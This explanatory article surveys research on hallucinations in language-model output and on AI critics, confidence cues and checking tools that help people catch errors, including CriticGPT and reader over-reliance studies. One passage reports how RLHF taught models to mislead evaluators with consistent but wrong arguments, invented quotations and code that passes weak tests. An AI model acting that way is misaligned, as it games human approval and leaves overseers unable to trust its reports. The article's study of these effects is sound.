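# AI tools that help people check generated text for factual errors

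## Why readers miss errors in fluent text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce summaries, answers and computer code that are mostly correct but sometimes false. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for output that seems plausible but is untrue or unsupported by the source it should be based on. Because hallucinations usually look like the correct text around them, researchers and software companies have built AI tools that help people find them. These range from models that write criticisms of an answer to links and confidence labels shown beside it. People can still make mistakes when using an accurate tool, because they can ignore a correct warning or believe a wrong one.

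In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, the researcher Sam Illingworth (2026) describes such an error from the user's side. In April 2026 he asked Claude to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018, and the summary stated that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study of poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester for people living with mental health needs and one in Bristol for asylum seekers and refugees. The participants wrote poems about environmental change, and Illingworth and Jack analysed the poems for what the participants knew and thought about it. The study did not examine memory, and the figure of 27% appears nowhere in the paper. The summary also had the year wrong.

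Anyone else would have seen a well-written paragraph with the confident tone of an abstract and a precise percentage, which, Illingworth remarks, makes a sentence feel checked. Finding the error meant opening the original, which he estimates takes about two minutes, but a reader needs a reason to do it. When the source does not exist, it is hard to know when to stop searching. A citation researcher writing in The Scholarly Kitchen (2023) spent 20 minutes looking for a study that ChatGPT had attributed to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, then asked a news editor at the association's journal *Science*, who had not heard of it either. Illingworth reports that invented references have since almost disappeared from his own use. He now sees overclaims instead, which a reader cannot catch by quickly checking that the paper exists. The source is real, but the summary goes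 further than the source does, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause.

In Illingworth's case, Claude was the generator, the model that wrote the text, and he was the reader, the person who has to judge it. The statement about memory was a claim, a single statement that can be true or false. One sentence may contain several claims. A second AI system that helped him judge the text would have been an assistant, which may be the same model as the generator. The assistant could have shown him evidence, such as the paper's paragraph describing the workshops, and left the conclusion to him. Or it could have given a verdict, its own judgment that the 27% claim was false. A verdict saves the reader work but can be wrong. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right.

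### Fluent whether or not it is true

A language model becomes fluent by learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling and grammar follow consistent patterns, which the model learns almost perfectly. A particular person's birthday may appear once or not at all, and other people's birthdays don't help to predict it. OpenAI compares this to training a program on labelled photographs of pets, which can teach it to tell cats from dogs but not to predict when a given cat was born. The model must still predict a next word, and the likeliest continuation of "was born on" is a date.

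In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek gave a third answer. All three were wrong, but each was worded like a competent definition. Later stages of training remove many such errors, but not all.

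Readers have some reason to trust polished, detailed prose. A person who writes that an effect was 27% has usually read or measured something, and careful wording tends to come from someone who took care over the content too. A generator can easily produce specific figures and careful wording even when the content is wrong. In the survey experiments of *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), detection rules flagged some participants as probable AI users, and human raters scored their answers as more polished and more detailed than the rest. People also can't easily discount these signs by recognising machine prose. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants rated whether a human or a machine had written news fragments, and their average ratings for the two kinds were practically the same.

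Recognising a machine's style is a different task from recognising a falsehood, and general wariness seems to do little for the second. Research summarised in *Industrialized Deception* (2026) found that more suspicious readers were no more accurate at detection. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants had knowingly met a hallucination, and more than half of those named poor content quality as the main sign. Readers who rely on this sign are likely to miss errors in text that seems well made. A survey of this kind cannot show how many such errors the participants had accepted, and 14% of them were unsure whether they had ever met a hallucination.

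### What readers can tell from the text alone

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measures how well people judge whether a model's answers are correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional difficulty, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. In the first experiment, 122 participants saw each answer with the explanation that the model gives by default. The researchers also recorded the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its answer, but did not show it to the participants.

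The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 on both sets of multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on the trivia, while readers' ratings scored between 0.59 and 0.60 on all three. The models' internal confidence therefore distinguished right from wrong answers moderately well, but the explanations conveyed hardly any of that information to readers.

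The participants also thought the multiple-choice answers were more accurate than they were. This finding calls for some caution because the researchers chose questions evenly across levels of model confidence, which brought in many that the models got wrong (GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the set, PaLM2 on 50%). That mix does not explain why participants had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, since the AUC does not depend on the proportion of each.

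In a second experiment, the team varied the length of the explanations. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", about nine words in all. Readers believed the answer more when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest kind. Readers seem to have taken length itself as a sign of reliability.

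Readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The researchers found this by keeping only the cases in which "I am not sure" went with low confidence and "I am sure" with high confidence. But on the multiple-choice questions, where readers also had to choose an answer themselves, their choices became no more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know which one to choose instead. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

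The participants had no specialist knowledge and were told not to look anything up for the trivia questions. An expert with a search engine would do better. But participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not reliably better at judging the model's answers about it. A reader who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as the participants.

Wrong answers may be convincing partly because of how developers finish training a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and further training shifts the model toward outputs that earn high ratings. If raters miss an error, the training rewards it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They had people judge the outputs of two small models of the time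 before and after such training. In one task, 35 experienced readers saw a long passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers about the passage was correct. In the other, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

The training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their outputs more often. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward imitated human judgments of similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For programs that were wrong both times, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators spent slightly more time on the programs and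 wrote slightly more tests after the training than before, so they were not making less effort.

According to their comments, a model before the training might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to catch. After the training, its arguments were consistent, its invented quotations and statistics looked relevant, and its fallacies were subtler. Incorrect programs became harder to read, so people relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness instead, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

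The sizes of these effects are specific to this set-up. Three minutes is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) carefully, the models had only seven billion parameters, and the reward for programs was an automatic stand-in that approved any program passing the two simplest tests. The experiment shows that ordinary training for approval can make errors more convincing, but it does not measure how strong the effect is in a model of late 2026.

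### Scoring the right and the wrong cases apart

Wen and colleagues could see the damage because they counted approvals of wrong outputs separately. A study of AI help must do the same, because readers' average accuracy can rise even as they get much worse at the cases human checking is meant to catch. In an invented example, a reader judges 100 claims, first alone and then with an assistant whose verdicts are right on 80 and wrong on 20.

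| Invented example | Assistant right (80 claims) | Assistant wrong (20 claims) | All 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 56 correct (70%) | 14 correct (70%) | 70% |
| Reader with assistant | 76 correct (95%) | 4 correct (20%) | 80% |

The last column shows a gain of ten points. In the middle column, the reader's score falls from 70% to 20% because they now misjudge ten claims they would have judged correctly alone, which is over-reliance. The four misses that remain in the first column are under-reliance. The reader with the assistant scores the same as the assistant alone, so the pair has not reached complementarity, which means judging more accurately together than either does alone. This reader adds little as a check on the assistant's mistakes.

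The average depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is that share, then

average accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when it is wrong).

Experimenters often set *p* themselves by planting errors, and two studies with identical human behaviour can then report opposite averages.

Shaw and Nave (2026) provide real figures of this kind in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A third worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right on the puzzles where it was correct and 31.5% where it was wrong. If the chatbot were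 right half the time, they would average about 51%, which would look like a modest benefit. By the formula above, access to this chatbot would raise the average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, provided that people's behaviour stayed the same. But people would still score 14 points lower with it than alone on the kinds of question it got wrong.

The participants opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles. When they did and the answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot raised their confidence in their own answers from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100, although about half of the chatbot's answers were false. These errors were planted, and planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. They were probably easy to accept because people readily make the same errors unaided.

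In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions that one model got wrong almost every time. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. Where money was not at stake, correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, so the advice replaced answers that people would have got right. One of the experiments also measured confidence, which rose on average from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

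Paying people ten cents for a correct answer and deducting ten for a wrong one made them somewhat more careful. In the third experiment, where people saw a reminder of the payment before every question, they consulted the model less and answered 16% of questions correctly instead of 11%. They declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, still far below the 41% among people who faced the same payments without AI. The effect persisted when the advice appeared without being requested, as a search engine's summary does.

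Such deference is unusual. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people who receive advice from another person typically move only about a third of the way toward it, even when moving halfway would serve them better. A study in which the advice is nearly always wrong cannot detect this under-reliance, because ignoring the advice is the better choice. It also cannot show whether people give up "I don't know" as an answer just as readily when the AI is usually right.

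## What surveys of hallucination have found

Most research on hallucination concerns the models that make false statements and ways to stop them from doing so. Readers appear in it mainly as people who might be misled. The quickest way to see this is to read survey papers, which collect and classify a field's results. There are now many of these, and Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, compare their survey with eleven earlier ones.

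### From single-purpose programs to chatbots

Ji, Lee and colleagues wrote *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) before chatbots came into general use. Most of the programs they reviewed did one job each, such as summarising news articles, translating sentences or turning a table of basketball statistics into a match report. Such a program usually has an input that its output should follow, so Ji and colleagues define hallucination as text that makes no sense or is unfaithful to that input.

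Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary gives the year as 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The article also discusses the prospects for a COVID-19 vaccine without mentioning China, and the summary adds that China has started clinical trials. The addition may well be true. Ji and colleagues point out that correct additions can make a summary more informative, although most researchers distrust them because they can't be verified from the source. In the bad summary that Illingworth received, the wrong year was an intrinsic error and the claim about memory was closer to an extrinsic one.

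This scheme is awkward to apply to chatbots, because people ask them about anything and often supply no source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a different division. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, from text the user supplied, or from the model's own reasoning. Both schemes classify an error by what it conflicts with, which helps in working out what a reader would need to catch it.

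| Type | Example | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The summary dates the Ebola vaccine to 2021, the article to 2019 | The source document |
| Extrinsic | The summary adds Chinese vaccine trials that the article does not mention | The source document to notice the addition, and outside evidence to judge it |
| Factuality: contradiction | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone | Outside evidence |
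| Factuality: fabrication | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger" | Outside evidence, and enough knowledge to stop searching |
| Faithfulness: instruction | Asked to translate a question about France's capital, the model answers it | The original request |
| Faithfulness: context | The supplied text puts the Nile's source in the Great Lakes region, the summary in mountain ranges | The supplied text |
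| Faithfulness: logic | From 2*x* = 8, the model concludes that *x* = 3 | The answer itself, and the skill to follow it |

Some of the model errors presented in the survey by Huang and colleagues take expertise to spot. One output blames phenylketonuria, an inherited disease, on a mutation in the haemoglobin gene and then describes the effect on oxygen transport. A geneticist would reject this at once, but other readers would have to look up the gene, and they would have no reason to doubt it. Another output says that people widely recognise the Eiffel Tower as the start of green architecture. No single document refutes that, so a reader has to know the history of the subject. Careful people can also miss errors that take only attention to catch. When discussing the equation in the last row, Huang and colleagues at one point give the model's wrong answer as 4, which is the right answer.

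The types overlap, and later authors have changed their meaning. The wrong date for the Ebola vaccine is both a factual error and an unfaithful summary. In Ji and colleagues' sense, a reader can detect an intrinsic error from the source document alone. Alansari and Luqman also call it intrinsic when a chatbot names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, although the only "source" this contradicts is the correct answer, so intrinsic errors in their sense can't always be detected that way. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, regards the inconsistent definitions as a serious obstacle to comparing results across studies.

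*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination mathematically, as an answer that falls outside the set of acceptable answers to a question. It also adds "procedural" hallucination, in which every statement is true but the model had no sound basis for making it, so a reader could not detect the problem by checking the facts. Alansari and Luqman trace the causes of hallucination through six stages of a model's development and pay particular attention to languages with little training text.

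Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, arrange the field as a grid, with cause, detection, mitigation and prevention on one axis and data, training and generation on the other. Their search found 157 articles, of which they kept 30. They dropped 58 because they could not get the full text, so the survey covers only a selection of the literature, and they do not claim otherwise. The grid has no category for the reader. Lamba and colleagues draw on psychology, but they use it to describe the model's behaviour, comparing hallucination with human confabulation and source amnesia.

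### Causes in data, training and generation

Some errors come from the training data. Ji and colleagues describe a training set that pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia biography with the article's first sentence. In 62% of the pairs, the sentence contains information missing from the box, so a model trained on them learns to add facts. Chatbots also repeat popular mistakes from their training text, such as the belief that Edison invented the light bulb. They have little information about rare subjects, and without access to newer information, they may answer questions about recent events with outdated or invented facts.

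Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only to predict the next word will make errors even if its training data contain none. They consider using such a model to classify statements as valid or invalid, accepting any statement to which it assigns a high enough probability. The model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate when classifying statements. This result implies a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which the training text repeats many times.

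Later training can reduce or increase hallucination. Huang and colleagues report evidence that teaching a model new facts at this stage makes it more likely to make up others, and that training on human ratings makes models more likely to agree with the user. Errors also arise as the model writes, because it picks each word partly at random, which makes the text more varied but raises the chance of a false statement. Each word also depends on the ones before it, so one error can lead to several.

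Developers try to remove these errors, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against them. Suppose a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess then earns *p* points on average, while declining earns none, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, a guess earns

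*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of one point the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points only if it is more than 75% sure.

OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

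Kalai and colleagues tested how a simple remedy fares under this scoring. They had four leading models of late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Wrong answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 28% to 9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who judged the models by accuracy alone would reject the remedy. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question and scored the answers by it, the remedy improved the results of all four. The experiment shows that common tests penalise caution, but it cannot show how much of the hallucination in today's chatbots is due to those tests, because companies also choose models on other grounds.

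Whether hallucination can be eliminated depends on how it is defined. Cossio sets out a proof from an earlier paper that every computable model must hallucinate. Given a list of all models and a list of all questions, the proof defines the "correct" answer to the first question as one that differs from the first model's answer, and so on down the lists, so every model is wrong at least once. Li and colleagues also consider hallucination unavoidable, while OpenAI says it is avoidable because a model can decline to answer. The proof and OpenAI's position are compatible, since the proof counts any response other than the single correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The proof also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong on questions that people actually ask.

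### Limits of detection and mitigation

Alansari and Luqman sort automatic detectors into five families and report a weakness in each:

- Detectors that look up evidence depend on the quality of what they find.
- Detectors that learn from labelled examples need many good labels.
- Detectors that use the model's own uncertainty often miss errors made with high confidence.
- Detectors that compare several answers to the same question have trouble with subtle factual errors.
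- Detectors that compare numerical representations of meaning can do worse on unfamiliar subjects and in languages with little training text.

They recommend combining detectors. They also recommend combining mitigation methods, as they find no single method that removes hallucination completely. Instructions to the model, step-by-step reasoning and further training each help to some extent. So does retrieval, in which the system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model, but Huang and colleagues note that systems with retrieval still hallucinate. The model may misreport a document it has just received, as in the Nile example.

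Progress is also difficult to measure. Older automatic scores for summaries count the words shared with a reference text, so one wrong date barely lowers the score. Ji and colleagues cite a finding that 25% of the summaries from leading systems of the time contained hallucinations that such scores did not show. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* reports that no widely accepted metric or dataset yet captures every aspect of the problem.

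### How much the surveys say about readers

In their survey, Ji and colleagues describe people as raters who either score the amount of hallucination in a text or compare the text with a reference. Researchers use these judgments as the standard because automatic measures are unreliable, although Wen and colleagues have since shown that raters under time pressure accept many wrong outputs. Alansari and Luqman add that errors are harder to spot now than in the output of early language models, which often wrote obvious nonsense.

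Cossio goes further and includes a section on readers, about two pages in a survey of more than forty. It covers readers' trust in fluent prose and three biases. Automation bias leads readers to trust an answer because it came from a machine, especially when they are busy or know little about the subject. Confirmation bias makes them less critical of statements they already believe. The third bias is that they may overestimate how well they understand a topic, and so how well they can judge an explanation of it. Cossio adds that in experiments, people told that a decision aid was fallible still tended to prefer its output to their own judgment.

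Cossio concludes from this that hallucination is partly a problem of interface design, and suggests confidence displays, links from statements to their sources, and prompts that encourage people to ask how the model knows something. The diagnosis is based on other people's studies, which Cossio describes in a sentence or two without sample sizes or error counts. Cossio explains why the remedies should help and gives one example, a medical model that shows references and confidence levels, but gives no figures for how many more errors readers caught. Cossio also warns that disclaimers and uncertainty indicators may fail to correct over-reliance, and a confidence display may fail for the same reason.

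### Error rates in late 2026

Error rates depend heavily on the product and the question. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots and AI search products, carried out for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. In October 2026, 13.9% of answers to questions about how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Across all the questions, which also covered candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error.

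On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one answer about Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through Claude's programming interface instead of the ordinary website. The nonprofit said it had compared results from both and found them similar. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

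A test earlier in the year found much higher error rates. According to Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections*, the think tank Demos put 75 questions about Scotland's 2026 election to five AI services and found factual errors in 34.1% of all responses and 46.2% of ChatGPT's. The errors included wrong election dates and invented candidates. The tests differed in their questions, their country and what they counted as an error, so the gap between 46.2% and one in ten does not measure how much ChatGPT improved.

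In AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024), election officials and AI researchers rated more than half of the answers from five models as inaccurate. Chatbots have very probably become better at such questions since then, but the two US tests cannot show by how much. None of these election tests measured how often a chatbot misreports a scientific paper or a contract.

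### Do readers need tools because models err?

Even a low error rate per claim adds up over a long text. If a text contains *n* independent claims, each with probability *p* of being true, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − *p*ⁿ. For 30 claims that are each 97% likely to be true, this chance is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. It falls to 26% if *p* is 99%, and to 3% if *p* is 99.9%.

Claims in a real text are not independent, since one mistake often leads to others. Suppose the 30 claims form ten groups of three, and the claims in a group are always true or false together. With each claim still 97% likely to be true, the chance of an error somewhere in the text falls to about 26%. The average number of false claims is still 0.9, but they are concentrated in fewer texts, each with at least three. A reader who finds one error therefore has good reason to check the rest of the text.

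None of this yet shows that readers need tools. Many errors are harmless, and looking up a single important fact may be enough. A tool is useful only if it leads readers to errors they would have missed and helps them more than its own mistakes harm them. That becomes harder as models improve and false claims become rarer. A hypothetical checker might catch 90% of false claims and wrongly flag 5% of true ones. Among 1,000 claims of which 30 are false, it would give 27 correct warnings and about 49 false alarms, so roughly one warning in three would be right. If only one claim in 1,000 were false, it would give about one correct warning and 50 false alarms, and readers would soon learn to ignore it.

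Better generators might also make checking tools unnecessary. Models can already decline questions that they would once have answered wrongly, and developers can check answers automatically before anyone reads them. The simple remedy that Kalai and colleagues tested cut wrong answers by about two thirds in three of the four models and by a third in the other. If an automatic checker is reliable enough to advise readers, the developer could instead use it to correct or delete doubtful claims before readers see them, and readers would then need no training, extra time or warnings.

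This is a good argument against a tool that only passes on a verdict the system could have acted on itself. It is weaker when the reader has information the system lacks. Illingworth could see that the summary of his paper was wrong because he had written the paper. The false claims that remain after automatic correction are the ones that both the generator and the checker accepted, and a second verdict from the same checker would only make them look safer. Readers might still catch them if they can examine the evidence independently.

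Errors also become harder to notice as they become rarer, partly because the same amount of checking finds fewer of them. If each claim takes two minutes to check, as Illingworth estimated for his, and 3% are false, a reader checking claims at random finds an error about every 67 minutes. If one in 1,000 is false, it takes about 33 hours. Almost everyone would stop long before that, and after hundreds of correct claims they would have good grounds for trusting the next one. This is a calculation about time, not an experimental result, but it suggests that unaided checking will decline as generators get better. A voter with one registration deadline to confirm can easily spend two minutes on it at any of these error rates, but someone reading a summary with 30 claims has more use for help that picks out the few worth checking.

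## Written critiques of summaries and code

In a written critique, an AI assistant points out specific flaws in an answer, for example that a summary gives the year as 2021 when the article has 2019. A reader can usually confirm such a complaint faster than they could search the whole text for errors. But the assistant can miss a flaw or report one that does not exist, and an invented criticism can look as plausible as a real one.

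### Finding flaws in summaries

OpenAI tested this kind of help a few months before it released ChatGPT. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worked with summaries that each covered one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. They trained one language model to imitate contractors' examples of several tasks: writing a summary, judging whether a summary had any flaw, critiquing it, judging whether a critique was helpful, and revising the summary in response. In one example, the king in a story turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, the critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary mentions this.

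The training data included about 15,000 critiques of summaries. The same model wrote both the summaries and the critiques, so the critiques drew on no extra knowledge.

In the main experiment, raters listed as many flaws as they could find in summaries of passages of about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from people doing the task honestly, and from people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect.

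Raters who were shown critiques listed about 50% more flaws than those who weren't, and took roughly the same time. In an earlier test, raters found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and spent about six minutes on each summary in all three cases. In the main experiment, raters without critiques criticised 54% of the model's own summaries and gave them an average of 5.6 out of 7, while raters with critiques criticised 78% and gave them 4.9.

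Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. More criticism is an improvement only if it is correct, so Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to check the raters' lists. These writers considered 73% of the unaided raters' critiques valid and 71% of the assisted raters' critiques. The share of invalid critiques was therefore similar, but assisted raters made more of them because their lists were longer, about 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23, based on the averages.

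Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws. Most of the additional flaws they listed were minor, and most were omissions. They found only modestly more inaccuracies, which matter most to a reader looking for false statements. The researchers had first tried a different test, in which raters chose the better of two answers and were marked correct if they agreed with the majority of five unaided raters. Critiques written by people improved the choices, but those written by the model made a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

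### Recognising a flaw and stating it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues compare this to people, who can easily tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog but may struggle to explain what makes it a cat. They measured the difference by having the model write two answers to a question and choosing between them in two ways. One choice used the model's own estimate of the probability that each answer was flawed. The other used a critique of each answer, which a person judged for validity and severity. The gap is then

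quality of the answer chosen by the probability − quality of the answer chosen by the critiques.

The gap was positive for summaries, meaning the model's probability alone was a better guide than its written critiques. The gap was about the same for small and large models, although the larger ones wrote more helpful critiques. On some artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, it was negative. The researchers suspect this was because a perfect checker discarded every false critique, but no checker corrected the probability.

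One possible reason for the gap on summaries is that a model can use clues that are not themselves flaws. For instance, it might recognise the style of a contractor whose summaries are often poor, without having found anything wrong with the summary it is judging. Other clues may concern a real error that the model cannot describe. A reader who sees only critiques gets neither kind of clue, and may take an answer with no serious criticism to be sound even when the model gives it a high probability of being flawed. The assistant could also show the probability, but the reader would then have a warning with no specific claim to check.

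### Training a critic on planted bugs

Two years later, another OpenAI team trained a critic for computer code. The critic that McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built is called CriticGPT and belongs to the GPT-4 family of models. It learned from rankings of critiques as well as from examples, in these steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle errors, or bugs, into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
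2. The same contractors ranked four critiques of the altered code: three by models and one made up of their own descriptions of the bugs. They also rated whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug, missed anything severe, or contained trivial or invented problems.
3. The researchers trained a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rank a critique.
4. Reinforcement learning then shifted the critic toward critiques that the reward model scored highly.
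5. When the finished critic reviews new code, a search produces 28 candidate critiques and selects one.

The planted bugs gave the contractors specific errors to look for. When the contractors compared critiques of ordinary poor code with no known bug, they often disagreed about which critique was better, and a reward model learns little from inconsistent rankings.

The search in the last step controls how long a critique becomes. Each comment begins with a quotation from the code, so the search makes the critic start a new quotation, generates four continuations, keeps the best two and repeats this for four rounds. It then selects the critique with the highest value of

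reward score + *λ* × number of quotations,

where *λ* is a number that the researchers choose. A higher *λ* favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python, the programming language used. The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code and consult reference manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

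Raters who did not know the source of each critique preferred those by OpenAI's CriticGPT to a contractor's 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. They also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time, the comparison OpenAI gives in its announcement of CriticGPT. The set contained only bugs that a person had already noticed, which gives human reviewers an advantage. Preference rates also do not measure how many bugs a critique caught.

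To test how people work with CriticGPT, the researchers gave contractors a review form already filled in with its comments. The contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of unaided contractors. So the contractors removed some of CriticGPT's mistakes but kept others, including some they would probably not have made themselves. Raters preferred the joint reviews to unaided ones 60% of the time, slightly less often than they preferred CriticGPT's.

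One example shows why false comments can be hard to spot. The critic reviewed a short encryption program and warned that it imported a library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library, and that it discarded a tag needed to detect tampering. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on this program is invented, but do not say which. Both warnings sound expert, and a reader would have to know the library to judge them.

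To study the gap between recognising and stating a flaw, the team also trained separate models to recognise code that contained an inserted bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, CriticGPT still named the bug about 54% of the time. One model can therefore state a flaw that another fails to recognise, as well as the reverse, so a low estimated probability of error is not a good reason to withhold a critique.

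### Thoroughness and invented criticisms

McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting of *λ* would help people most. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, offer a way to think about it. They built a later code reviewer for OpenAI's programming assistant Codex, and argue that developers will stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Suppose a comment has probability *p* of being correct. A correct comment saves the reader *S*, a false alarm costs *F*, and checking the comment costs *V* either way. Showing it is worthwhile on average if

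*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0,

which means that *p* must be greater than (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*).

In an invented example, a serious error wastes an hour and a false alarm wastes five minutes. If the reader can check a comment in two minutes, it is worth showing when it has more than about an 11% chance of being right. If checking takes 20 minutes, the threshold rises to about 38%. For a trivial error that wastes only five minutes, the threshold is 70% even when checking takes two minutes. A critic should therefore use a lower threshold for serious errors and for errors that readers can easily check. This calculation assumes that readers do check. If they accept comments on trust, the checking time, *V*, drops to zero, but a false comment can do much more harm because it may lead them to change something that was correct.

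Without such a threshold, a critic can produce many comments of little use. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares ChatGPT's reviews of 179 proposed code changes with earlier reviews by people. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions. It also raised many other points, about 40% of which were meaningful. Someone using it as a second reviewer would have to pick out the useful criticisms from a larger number of others.

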